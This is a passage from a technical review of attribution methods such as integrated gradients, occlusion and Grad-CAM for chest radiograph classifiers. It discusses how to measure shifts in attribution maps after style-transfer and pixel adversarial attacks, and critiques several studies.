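*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. The 1.33 is 1.33 points of raw score. Adding up the attributions within a region, such as the base of the left lung, therefore gives that region's contribution relative to the baseline. But positive and negative values within a region can cancel. For a classifier that grades diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues found negative attributions inside the lesions and positive ones around their edges. The total for a lesion could be close to zero even if the classifier relied on it heavily. Many published maps also show absolute values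 with the highest ones capped, so the brightness within a region no longer sums to its contribution.

The baseline's own score also matters. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero, so that the attributions divide up the radiograph's score itself. They had outputs between 0 and 1 in mind, whereas a raw score of zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5, which does not indicate an absence of disease. If a radiograph has a raw score of 1.2 and the baseline has a raw score of −2, the attributions add up to 3.2. They explain why the radiograph scores higher than the baseline, not why it crosses the decision threshold.

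In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they recommend checking the total and adding steps if needed. A correct total does not show that the attributions are assigned to the right inputs. Suppose the score equals the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 at the baseline to 1 and 3. Integrated gradients attributes the score's entire increase of 1 to the first input, whereas Shapley values, which average over the orders in which the inputs could be switched from their baseline to their final values, attribute half to each. Both methods give the correct total, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective.

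One proof shows that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only the straight-path method always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Other proofs single out the same method from different starting principles. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that each of these proofs fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so the method still rests on assumptions. None of the proofs establishes which baseline is right for a chest radiograph.

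### Occlusion

The most direct method is to cover part of the image and see what happens. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. If $x_{\setminus r}$ is the image with region $r$ covered, the effect of removing the region is

$$O_r = z(x) - z(x_{\setminus r})$$

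A positive value means the region supported the finding. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the most probable class and the probability of the correct class for each position of the square. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face but not the ball, the most probable class changed to "tennis ball".

Suppose covering a lung in the invented classifier sets that lung's haze to 0. Covering the left lung lowers the score from 4 to 2. Covering the right lung has an effect of 0, because the left lung alone is enough to reach the limit. Integrated gradients gave the right lung 1.33. Both values for the right lung are correct. Its haze helps raise the score from the baseline, but the score would be just as high without it.

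The effects of covering regions separately therefore need not sum to the effect of covering them together. Here the two separate effects sum to 2, but covering both lungs lowers the score by 4. If both lungs had a haze of 4, covering either one alone would not change the score, and an occlusion map would be blank. Diseases that affect both lungs could easily produce this result.

Occlusion only requires the ability to run the classifier, but it takes many runs. On a 224-pixel radiograph, moving a 32-pixel square 8 pixels at a time takes 25 positions in each direction, or 625 runs. Three-dimensional scans can take far more. *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* (Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues, 2022) describes covering CT scans with cubes 4 units wide. For a scan 128 units wide in each direction, this gives a 32 by 32 by 32 map, which takes 32,768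 runs. Larger patches need fewer runs but locate the evidence less precisely, and patches that are too small may leave enough of a large opacity visible to keep the score from changing.

Even a precise map shows only where the evidence is. Gandomkar and colleagues showed 36 radiologists occlusion maps of 20 lung CT cases and asked them to describe the highlighted areas. The radiologists agreed on the main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", for only 5 of 41 areas. In the three benign cases that the program had misclassified as malignant, most of the radiologists called the highlighted area a nodule, so the map gave them little reason to doubt the program. The task was hard because each map came with a single slice, on which a vessel in cross-section can look like a nodule. But the problem is worse for style changes, because a highlight over the base of a lung doesn't show whether the classifier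 responded to the area's brightness, texture or outline.

### What should replace the missing tissue?

Integrated gradients and occlusion both need an image without the evidence. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image because it shows no objects. But black on a radiograph means air, so an all-black radiograph does not show a healthy chest, and the classifier was presumably never trained on one.

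A black baseline can also hide dark signs of disease. Integrated gradients multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, so a pixel as dark as the baseline gets zero attribution, however much the classifier depends on it. In a pneumothorax, those pixels may be the ones that matter. A white baseline can similarly hide effusions and consolidation, which appear bright. Schlegel (2026), in *Detecting Pneumonia from Chest X-Rays*, tried both baselines on a classifier of children's radiographs and got noticeably different maps, with sharper ones from the black baseline. He compared them by eye in a blog post, so this is only an illustration, and a sharper map is not necessarily more accurate.

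Replacing the black image with a blurred copy of the radiograph avoids some of this, but a diffuse haze survives blurring, so the baseline may still contain the pneumonia. Random noise contains no pneumonia, but it does not look like a chest. Expected gradients, another method, averages the results over many real radiographs used as baselines. Each baseline is realistic, but halfway along the path the image is a blend of two patients, with two sets of ribs.

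Occlusion has a similar problem when it covers a region with a grey square. On a dark lung, the square can resemble consolidation, and its sharp edges activate edge filters. Suppose the square counts as a haze of 3 in the invented classifier. Covering the left lung then gives a total of 5, and covering the right gives 7. The score stays at 4 both times, so the map assigns no importance to either lung.

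*Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis* (Lenis, Major and colleagues, 2020) tries to fix this by filling the hole with healthy tissue, a technique called inpainting. The paper trains a network on healthy images with pieces cut out. The network fills each hole from the edges inwards, using only the pixels outside it, and its training rewards both accurate local detail and a plausible overall appearance. The attribution map is the smallest region that, once replaced, brings the probability of disease below the decision threshold. A second network learns to predict this region in one pass, which avoids a separate search for each image.

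Lenis and colleagues tested the inpainting on mammograms. The classifier's AUROC was 0.89 on the original scans and stayed at 0.89 when they inpainted healthy tissue, which suggests that the inpainting itself did little damage. It dropped to 0.86 when they inpainted diseased tissue. They take this as evidence that the classifier is sensitive to the diseased regions. It is, but if the inpainting had removed all the evidence of disease, the classifier would have done no better than chance, an AUROC of 0.5. The inpainted patches may have missed parts of the masses, or the classifier may have used the surrounding tissue. The scans with masses also came from a different release of the data than the healthy ones, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the release.

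The evidence is thinner for chest radiographs. On a test set of 52 healthy patients and 52 with tuberculosis, inpainting healthy tissue lowered the AUROC only from 0.89 to 0.88. Lenis and colleagues could not test inpainting diseased tissue, because nobody had marked where the disease was. So the method appears harmless on radiographs, but they did not show that it removes disease. In a restyled radiograph, an inpainting network trained on unaltered images may fill the hole with tissue in the unaltered style, which would remove both the disease and the altered style.

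Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, apply the same idea to integrated gradients. They argue that a medical baseline should have little evidence for the disease, look like a real image and stay close to the patient's own image. So they use a generated healthy version of the patient's image as the baseline. They report more faithful maps than with standard baselines on three medical datasets. They also prove that if the baseline differs from the radiograph only in the diseased pixels, every other pixel gets an attribution of exactly zero.

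That result follows from the factor $x_i - x'_i$ and would hold for any classifier, even a useless one. A clean map may therefore reflect the quality of the generator more than the behaviour of the classifier. The same factor can hide a classifier's weaknesses. Suppose a classifier relies partly on a letter that the technician placed in the corner of the image. The generated healthy version has the same letter in the same place, so the letter gets no attribution. The map correctly explains the difference between the two images but does not show that the classifier depends on the letter.

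### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM needs no baseline. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the feature maps of a late layer, which respond to complex patterns but still record roughly where they are. If $A^k_p$ is the activation of feature map $k$ at position $p$, and there are $N$ positions, the weight of the map for finding $c$ is its average gradient:

$$a^c_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_p}$$

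Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results and sets negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$M^c_p = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k a^c_k A^k_p\Big)$$

In a network that averages its last feature maps and takes a weighted sum, as ResNets and DenseNets usually do, the map's values before the ReLU, summed over all positions, exactly equal the raw score minus the constant $b_c$. In other networks, the weights are only a local approximation and have the same weakness as input gradients where the score is flat.

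The ReLU breaks this sum. Suppose there are two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells. One has a single activation of 4 at the top left and a weight of 0.5. The other has a single activation of 4 at the bottom right and a weight of −0.25. The raw map is

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} - 0.25\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The top left adds 2 to the raw score for the finding and the bottom right subtracts 1, so the score is 1 if $b_c$ is zero. The ReLU sets the −1 to zero, so the final map shows only the top left.

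The bottom right appears in the map only when we explain the negated score, $-z_c$. The weights become −0.5 and 0.25, the raw map has −2 at the top left and 1 at the bottom right, and the ReLU now keeps the 1. Selvaraju and colleagues describe this version as showing the regions that would make the network change its decision.

Grad-CAM drops the negative values because in a photograph they probably belong to other objects, such as the dog in a picture of a cat and a dog. In a radiograph they may be the cause of an error. Suppose a style change raises the activation at the bottom right from 4 to 12 and changes nothing else. The raw map there falls to −3 and the raw score to −1, so the probability drops from 0.73 to 0.27 and the classifier stops reporting the finding. The finished Grad-CAM map stays the same, with a 2 at the top left, but the map of the negated score rises from 1 to 3 at the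 bottom right.

Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. For a 224-pixel image, the last feature maps of a ResNet-50 have 7 × 7 cells, so each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. If the radiograph covers 35 cm, each square is 5 cm wide, while a lung nodule is at most 3 cm across. Software usually enlarges the grid to the size of the image and smooths it, but this adds no information. The source of an activation may also lie outside its square, since each layer combines values from neighbouring positions. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from those layers distinguished classes less well.

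Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 photographs and found an average rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would mean that both methods rank the regions identically. The other methods they tried had lower correlations, and they concluded that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the network. But a correlation of 0.254 is still weak, so a Grad-CAM map is a poor substitute for measuring how the network's output changes when a region is removed.

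### Which score to explain

Every attribution method needs a target score, and the choice is easy to overlook when the classifier is correct. After an error, one can compute a map for the true class's score, the predicted class's score or the difference between them, and these maps may highlight different regions.

Researchers usually compute attribution maps for a class's raw score rather than its probability. In classifiers that pick one class per image, the probabilities must add up to one, so the probability of a class can rise merely because another class's score has fallen. Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores for this reason when they generated images that maximise a class. Chest classifiers avoid this problem because they use a separate sigmoid for each label. Their probability gradient is the raw-score gradient times $p(1-p)$, which rescales the map without changing its pattern.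 With integrated gradients, the pattern can change too, because $p(1-p)$ varies along the path and gives more weight to the part where the probability is near 0.5.

The separate sigmoids also mean that each error needs its own map. In one of Pal and colleagues' examples, the classifier labelled a radiograph with an effusion as emphysema. If it also missed the effusion, it made two errors. A map of the effusion score can show the remaining evidence for the effusion, and a map of the negated score can show the evidence against it. A map of the emphysema score can show the evidence for the false finding. The difference between the two scores doesn't determine either answer, because each finding has its own threshold.

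When a classifier picks one class, the difference between the class scores determines its answer. Schlegel's network gives one raw score for pneumonia and another for a healthy chest. Suppose these are 3 and 1, which makes the probability of pneumonia 0.88. If a style change raises the healthy score to 5 and leaves the pneumonia score at 3, the probability falls to 0.12, but a map of the pneumonia score may look exactly the same as before. The natural quantity to map here is the healthy score minus the pneumonia score, which has risen from −2 to 2.

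With integrated gradients, subtracting one class's map from another's gives the map of the difference between their scores, as long as both maps use the same baseline. This does not work for finished Grad-CAM maps, because the ReLU has already set their negative values to 0. A cell that adds 1 to the healthy score and −1 to the pneumonia score adds 2 to the difference, but the two maps show 1 and 0, and subtracting them gives 1. One has to compute Grad-CAM on the score difference itself.

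A map of the true class may reveal little about an error. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 assigned a probability above 99.99% to "airliner". Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still highlighted the right animals. The researchers present this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise, but it also means that someone who saw only those two maps could not tell that the network had gone wrong, or why. Investigating the error would require explaining the airliner score, or its margin over the dog and cat scores.

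## How to measure a shift in the map after a style change

When a restyled radiograph misleads a classifier, one can compare the attribution maps from before and after the style change. The two maps nearly always differ somewhere, so it is useful to measure by how much. The attribution shift is the measured difference between the original radiograph's map and the restyled version's map. Its size depends on how one pairs the images, scales the maps and chooses the measure. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the map changes when the classifier makes no mistake.

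### A fair pair of maps

The two maps should differ only in the style of the radiograph, with the patient, model weights, attribution method and target score held constant. Switching attribution methods, for example, would overwhelm any effect of style. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) compared three methods, including Grad-CAM, on a large public collection of chest radiographs and found consistently low overlap between the pixels they ranked highest.

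The target score is the easiest of these choices to get wrong. If each map explains the predicted class and restyling changes the prediction from pneumonia to healthy, the first map explains the pneumonia score and the second explains the healthy score. The maps may then differ even if the evidence for pneumonia has not moved. For a missed pneumonia, both maps should explain the raw pneumonia score or, in a network that picks one class, the same difference between class scores.

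Using the raw score also avoids a change of scale. If restyling moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.99, the factor $p(1-p)$ in the probability's gradient falls from 0.25 to about 0.01, which alone makes the gradient map about 25 times weaker.

With integrated gradients, the baseline has to stay the same too. If $x$ is the original radiograph and $\tilde{x}$ the restyled one, completeness then gives the shift a known total:

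$$\sum_i \big(\mathrm{IG}_i(\tilde{x}) - \mathrm{IG}_i(x)\big) = z(\tilde{x}) - z(x)$$

If the raw score falls from 2 to −1, the differences between the two maps add up to −3. This does not work if the baseline is a blurred copy of each image, because the baseline then changes with the style.

Finally, each position in the two maps must correspond to the same anatomy. This holds after a style change, which leaves the ribs in place. If the image has been rotated, its map must be rotated back before the comparison, or even a map that follows the anatomy perfectly will appear to shift.

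### Four measures

The simplest measure is the share of the attribution that falls inside the lungs. If $a_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$, and $L$ is the set of pixels inside a lung mask (an outline of the lungs), the share is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i\in L}|a_i|}{\sum_i |a_i|}$$

Both maps need the same mask, preferably one made from the original image, because a program that outlines lungs may fail on a restyled one. If the share of attribution inside the lungs fell from 0.70 to 0.40, that could be a warning sign, since classifiers can exploit scanner patterns, image borders and text markers. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* calls the result framing sensitivity, meaning that the prediction changes with the surroundings although the evidence of disease is intact.

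The lung share has to be compared with what chance would give. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) planted artefacts such as blur and watermarks in photographs of birds, then compared the share of attribution in the affected region with the share a random map would place there. On average, a random map gives a region a share equal to the fraction of the image it covers, so if the lungs fill 40% of the image, a share of 0.40 is no better than chance. The lung share doesn't change when attribution moves from one lung to the other. Measuring attribution to an enlarged heart would require a mask of the heart.

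To detect a shift within the lungs, one can compare the highest-ranked cells in the maps from before and after the style change. Suppose each map has 49 cells, as Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet-50 do, and one takes the top 10 from each. If the two sets share 6 cells, they contain 14 different cells in total, so the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. Two unrelated maps would share about two of their top 10 by chance, for an overlap of about 0.11. Dividing the 6 shared cells by the size of one set instead would give 0.6, so overlaps from different papers may not be comparable.

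The choice of 10 cells is arbitrary, so several cutoffs are worth trying. The overlap can also be too strict on full-resolution maps. If a thin bright line along the edge of the heart moves sideways by one pixel, the overlap may drop almost to zero. Averaging the pixels into larger cells first avoids this.

A rank correlation uses all the cells, not just the top ones. Kendall's version looks at every pair of cells and counts the pairs that have the same order in both maps, $C$, and the pairs that have the opposite order, $D$. For $n$ cells without ties,

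$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

If four cells rank 1, 2, 3, 4 in the original map and 2, 1, 3, 4 in the restyled one, five of the six pairs keep their order and one reverses, so Kendall's $\tau$ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (2019) reports this correlation and the overlap of the top 1,000 pixels for integrated gradients maps before and after an attack. A rank correlation counts background cells as much as cells over the disease, so reshuffling tiny background values can lower it even when the highlighted area stays in place.

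The fourth measure is SSIM, applied to two maps instead of two radiographs. It responds to the local pattern and the level of the values, but blank areas inflate it. In a window where both maps are zero, the formula gives 1. If 90% of the windows are blank in both maps and the rest score 0, the average is 0.9, even though the highlighted spot has moved to an entirely different place.

### Scaling can hide lost evidence

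Researchers often divide an attribution map by its own maximum before displaying it. Suppose an image has four regions, with attributions of 2, 1, 0 and 1 before restyling and 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5 afterwards. The total has halved, from 4 to 2, but dividing each map by its maximum gives 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5 in both cases, so the SSIM between the scaled maps is 1.

Dividing both maps by the same number preserves their difference in scale. If that number is 2, the maximum of the original map, the restyled map becomes 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0.25. SSIM is then 0.64 if we treat the four regions as one window and ignore SSIM's stabilizing constants.

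A common scale does not help the other three measures. The lung share, the top-cell overlap and the rank correlation depend only on relative values, so they come out the same for both maps under any scaling, and one also has to report the total. Suppose these are integrated gradients maps and the baseline has a raw score of −3. The radiograph's raw score has then fallen from 1 to −1, and at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier now misses the finding, even though the pattern of the map has not changed.

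Discarding the sign of the attributions can hide an even bigger change. If a region's attribution goes from 1 to −1, a map of absolute values doesn't change, and a map that keeps only positive values shows only a drop from 1 to 0.

### How much shift is normal?

Suppose restyling a radiograph makes a classifier miss a pneumonia, and the top-cell overlap between the maps from before and after restyling is 0.43. The classifier may have lost the evidence it was using, or its maps may move that much whenever anything about the image changes.

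The first control is to measure the shift on restyled radiographs that the classifier still labels correctly. Suppose an attack restyles 100 radiographs and causes errors on 40, where the overlap averages 0.43. If the overlap also averages 0.43 on the other 60, the shift accompanies the restyling whether or not the classifier errs. If it averages 0.80 on those 60, the shift is associated with the error. Someone who looked only at the 40 successful attacks could not tell these cases apart and would probably report the shift as a sign of the error in both.

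A difference in map shift between successful and failed attacks can still be misleading. Attacks succeed more easily when the radiograph originally scored just above the threshold or when they alter it more strongly. Stronger alterations probably move the maps more too, so successes might show a larger shift even if the shift had nothing to do with the errors. Comparing each success with a failure that had a similar original score and amount of alteration can reduce this bias. Explaining the predicted class would add a further bias, because only a successful attack changes which class's score the map explains.

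A second control is a harmless change about as large as the style change. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) varied the X-ray dose and rotated the images. The model's accuracy stayed stable, but the SSIM and overlap between its heat maps fluctuated notably. A shift after a style attack is therefore weak evidence unless it exceeds the shifts that harmless changes cause.

The closest harmless change to the feature-space attack of Xu and colleagues would use the same encoder and decoder, but change each channel's mean and spread at random within the range the attack searches. One would then check that the classifier's predictions stay the same. Decoding the image with its statistics unchanged, which Xu and colleagues use as a control, would show how much of the shift comes from reconstruction alone. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) similarly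 compares predictions on clean, noisy and pixel-attacked medical images.

The size of the change is hard to match because two alterations with the same pixel distance can affect a network very differently. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025), which tested attribution methods partly on chest radiographs, argues that looking alike is not enough for two images to count as similar. If the network processes them differently, a good map should change. It is therefore safer to match the control on several measures, such as pixel distance, LPIPS and the change in the network's activations.

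The third control is to retrain the network with the same design and training data but different random starting weights, because the resulting copies can be equally accurate and still rely on different regions. Suppose restyling moves the attribution to the collarbone in one copy and to the heart in four others. The collarbone result would be true of that copy, and would matter to a hospital that used it, but it would be wrong to present it as a property of the design.

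### Early observations under pixel attacks

Two studies from 2022 looked at maps of attacked chest radiographs. Both used pixel attacks rather than style changes, and neither measured the shift.

Wasserman (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained classifiers to detect pneumothorax on ChestX-ray14, some with an attention block that learns which positions in the feature maps to emphasise. Under the PGD attack, the ResNet-50 without attention occasionally produced very different Grad-CAM maps, but only when the attack succeeded. Comparing maps from successful and failed attacks is the right approach, but Wasserman looked at a select sample of images and gave no counts. The successful attacks may also have changed the pixels more than the failed ones.

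The attack often nearly inverted the other CNN's maps of skin and retina images, but it seemed to disturb that network's radiograph maps less. This CNN was InceptionResNetV2. The radiograph classifiers were still easy to mislead. The version with attention did worse than guessing once the permitted pixel change exceeded 0.00125, while the ResNet-50 without attention was 80.5% accurate even at 0.32. The gap is so large that the two networks may have used different pixel scales.

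*On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) compared small and large CNNs. On unaltered chest radiographs, a small five-layer network was 96.4% accurate and a ResNet-50 96.9%. A PGD attack reduced the small network's accuracy to 88.4% and the ResNet-50's to 0.8%. The small network's saliency maps mostly stayed the same. Some of the ResNet-50's maps also changed very little, even though almost all its answers were now wrong.

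Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the ResNet-50 relied on many features only weakly related to disease, so a small change to them could reverse its prediction without altering the map much. That is possible, but their maps are a poor test of it because they drew each one for the class the network predicted. After a successful attack, the two maps therefore explain different scores. In a network with two classes, the gradients of the two probabilities are equal and opposite, so a map of their absolute values would look the same for either class.

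### Ten methods under noise, compression and lower contrast

*Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* (Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) reports a more systematic test of the stability of ten attribution methods, eight for CNNs and two for transformers, another family of image models. One of the three datasets consists of 5,856 chest radiographs of children with and without pneumonia. The team altered all 624 test radiographs in three ways: lowering the contrast, applying JPEG compression and adding speckle, a grainy noise.

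They also attacked the maps directly, using 100 randomly chosen images for each method. The attack lowers the attribution of the pixels that ranked highest in the original map. It changes no pixel by more than 2/255 of the brightness range and keeps the classifier's answer the same.

Repetto and colleagues compared the maps using SSIM, the ordinary distance between their pixel values, and an agreement score of their own. To compute the agreement score, they average each map over 3 × 3 neighbourhoods, so that highlights a pixel apart still partly match. They then divide each map by its sum to get two distributions, $D_a$ and $D_b$, and subtract the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, from 1:

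$$\rho = 1 - \tfrac12\sum_i\left(D_{a,i}\log_2\frac{D_{a,i}}{M_i} + D_{b,i}\log_2\frac{D_{b,i}}{M_i}\right), \qquad M_i = \tfrac12(D_{a,i}+D_{b,i})$$

Dividing each map by its sum has the drawback described above, because two maps with the same pattern get a perfect score even if one has half the total of the other. Maps that disagree can also score high. For example, without the averaging step, maps with values 3, 1, 3, 1 and 1, 3, 1, 3 score 0.81 even though their highlights are in opposite places. A score of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated maps would score.

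The table gives the results for DenseNet-121, which was 95% accurate on unaltered radiographs. In each cell, the first number is the SSIM between the original and altered maps, and the second is the agreement score. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM.

| | Lower contrast | JPEG | Speckle | Attack on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
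| Accuracy of the classifier | 96% | 89% | 73% | 95% |
| Input gradient | 0.45 / 0.82 | 0.28 / 0.74 | 0.27 / 0.70 | 0.32 / 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 / 0.78 | 0.27 / 0.64 | 0.21 / 0.62 | 0.33 / 0.67 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.74 / 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.54 / 0.68 | 0.51 / 0.65 | 0.33 / 0.48 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.72 / 0.82 | 0.42 / 0.66 |

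Lower contrast is the closest of these alterations to a style change. It did not reduce this classifier's accuracy, but the SSIM between the integrated gradients maps was only 0.58. If a style attack on the same classifier also gave an SSIM of 0.58, the map would have shifted no more than it does after a harmless contrast change. Grad-CAM was steadier for this classifier, but not for every network. For ConvNeXt, a newer CNN, the SSIM between Grad-CAM maps under lower contrast was 0.73, and accuracy fell from 94% to 89%.

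The attack on the maps reduced Grad-CAM's SSIM to 0.33 without changing the classifier's predictions, so a large shift can occur without any error. Speckle did cause errors, but Repetto and colleagues averaged the shift over all test radiographs, so their figures do not show whether the maps shifted more on the radiographs the classifier misclassified.

Which method looks best also depends on the measure. Under lower contrast, Grad-CAM++ has a much higher SSIM than SmoothGrad, but the distance between its maps is also larger (18.3 against 8.0). This is probably because Grad-CAM++ highlights broad areas, where small differences add up over many pixels. Repetto and colleagues consider SmoothGrad the most robust method for CNNs overall. Its scores vary little across the table, and some of the remaining difference may come from the random noise it adds. Comparing two SmoothGrad maps of the same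 unaltered radiograph would measure the effect of that noise.

### Maps of restyled images

Searches of arXiv, PubMed and the wider web turned up no study that measures how style transfer changes attribution maps for chest radiographs. The closest studies either alter the appearance of radiographs by other methods or apply style transfer to other kinds of images.

Kuo, Tsai and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph*, photographed radiographs on computer monitors. The average AUROC across six findings for a classifier trained on digital radiographs fell from 0.86 on the originals to 0.77 on the photographs. In one example of consolidation, Grad-CAM highlighted the diseased right lower lobe on the original and the right collarbone on the photograph. For a version of the classifier trained on altered radiographs,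 Grad-CAM highlighted the lower lobe on both images.

This is a single example, and Kuo and colleagues' description implies that the first classifier still reported consolidation on the photograph. If so, the map moved a long way without a change in the answer. Their data could still be useful as a control. They photographed the same 202 radiographs with ten combinations of phone and monitor, so one could align the photographs and measure how far the maps move between devices when the classifier's answer stays correct.

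*WSAM* (Moreno-Vera, Medina and Poco, 2023) applied style transfer at several strengths to small everyday photographs of objects such as planes and compared the resulting Grad-CAM maps. The highlighted regions changed with the style, and some styles made the prediction worse while others improved it or had no effect. In the plane example, the maps stayed fairly constant for networks trained on restyled images.

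Moreno-Vera and colleagues also propose a measure of variation, but it multiplies each map by the class score before comparing. If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the map stays the same, the weighted map's values fall to a third, and the measure records a change. It also averages over all styles, so it cannot separate the styles that caused errors from those that did not.

*XIME3D* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) evaluates attribution methods under variations in CT pre-processing, which can also change how an image looks. For radiographs, the attacks by Gu and colleagues and by Pal and colleagues could supply the altered images. Radiologists would first need to confirm that the alterations had preserved the clinical findings, and the comparison would need to include failed attacks and randomly restyled copies as well as successful attacks.

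## Which regional changes cause the error

A large attribution shift can accompany an error without showing what caused it. Finding the cause requires measuring regional influence, which is how much of the change in the target score comes from restyling a given region. If restyling lowers the raw score for pneumonia from 2 to −1, the influences of the lungs, the heart and the rest of the image should together account for the drop of 3. A difference map cannot measure regional influence because it shows only how much each pixel changed, not how the classifier responded.

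### A large change can have no effect

For a small alteration, each pixel changes the raw score by roughly its gradient times its change in brightness. Suppose an alteration brightens 1,000 pixels in a corner by 40 grey levels and 1,000 pixels along the heart border by 2. If the gradient is 0 in the corner and −0.001 along the heart border, brightening the corner has no effect on the score, while brightening the heart border lowers it by 2. The difference map would still show the corner as 20 times brighter than the heart border.

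Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, compared how much attacks on everyday photographs changed each region with how important that region was to the attack. They divided each photograph into an 8 × 8 grid and measured a square's importance by how much smaller the attack's pixel changes could be if it was free to alter that square. For attacks that minimise the total squared change, the squares with the largest changes were usually also the most important. For attacks that minimise the largest change to any one pixel, the two usually differed. In one portrait, the changes covered the whole picture evenly, but the important squares were mostly on the face.

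Penalizing an attack for every unit of change favors changes that affect the model's prediction, but a style attack has no such penalty. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, much of the pixel change came from the decoder's imperfect reconstruction, which hardly affected accuracy. For a style attack, a difference map is therefore likely to be an even poorer guide to which regions influence the prediction.

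### Reading a cause off the perturbation

Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, fine-tuned a DenseNet-121 to sort chest radiographs into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. An attack that changed each pixel by at most 2.1% of the intensity range lowered its accuracy on 150 test images from 89.3% to 62.0%. In a map of the pixel changes, amplified tenfold, they saw structured noise concentrated in "anatomically informative regions". They concluded from this map that accuracy fell because the attack selectively disrupts the textures that best identify COVID-19.

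The fall in accuracy is well beyond chance, but the map doesn't support the explanation. The paper's formula is that of FGSM, which changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the same amount, so the size of the change should be nearly uniform across the image. An apparent concentration could come from something unrelated to the diagnosis, such as black background pixels that cannot get any darker. The explanation also fits the errors poorly, because accuracy fell most for normal radiographs, from 78% to 42%, compared with 100% to 72% for COVID-19.

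Gabriel and Yusuf also found that blurring the attacked images lowered accuracy further, to 34.7%, which they take as a sign that the network relies on fine texture. They don't report its accuracy on blurred images without an attack, so the blur alone may have caused most of the errors. Even if the network does rely on fine texture, this result doesn't show where in the chest that texture lies. Their dataset includes outlines of the lungs and infected areas, so they could have applied the same pixel changes only inside these outlines, then only outside, and compared the errors.

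Nakajima (2025), in the Kochi University of Technology master's thesis *A Study on Explainability of Medical Image Classification Models Using Adversarial Techniques*, proposes using pixel changes to explain a network's answers. Nakajima reasons that changes that reverse the network's answer must reveal what the network uses to tell the classes apart. Nakajima attacked each image with five steps of PGD, each of which moves a pixel up or down by a fixed amount, so the net change ranges from −5 to 5 units. Nakajima treats the pixels that moved in the same direction all five times as the most important.

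Nakajima then tested these pixels on their own. On one radiograph of pneumoconiosis, a lung disease caused by dust, the full set of changes made the network 99.7% confident that there was no finding. The selected changes alone made it 99.2% confident, and Nakajima reports similar results for other images. This test is better evidence than a map because it shows that the selected changes are enough to reverse the answer. But the thesis reports no test of the discarded changes or of a random selection of the same size, either of which might have worked as well. The selection also ignores the size of the gradient, so a pixel with a tiny gradient that is positive at every step counts as much as one with a gradient a thousand times larger. If the directions were random, one pixel in 16 would still move the same way five times.

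To make the network report pneumoconiosis in a healthy chest, the attack brightened the border of the lungs and darkened the area just inside it. It did the opposite to make the network miss the disease in a diseased chest. The maps led Nakajima to suspect that the network was relying on lung size, which is not the usual sign of the disease. Nakajima then measured the lungs in the 160 training images. The diseased lungs were 8% larger on average, and a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.003). Most of the diseased images came from one hospital and most of the healthy ones from another source, which may explain the difference.

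So the network could have used lung size as a shortcut, but that doesn't prove it did. Software had also cut the lungs out of the radiographs before training, which may have created some of the contrast at the border. A direct test would apply the changes at the border and those inside the lungs separately, or change only the size of the lungs.

In a later thesis from the same university, *Explainability of Chest X-ray Image Classification Models Using Adversarial Examples*, Shiiba (2026) tried seven attacks and mapped the strongest 15% of the pixel changes for some of them. On a VGG-16 trained to detect an enlarged heart, FGSM's strongest changes were in the middle of the lungs and along their borders. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that reverses the answer, made its strongest changes towards the top and bottom. The network was the same, so the maps must partly reflect the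 attack. On a vision transformer, which divides an image into square patches, DeepFool's changes were concentrated at the patch centres, whatever the disease.

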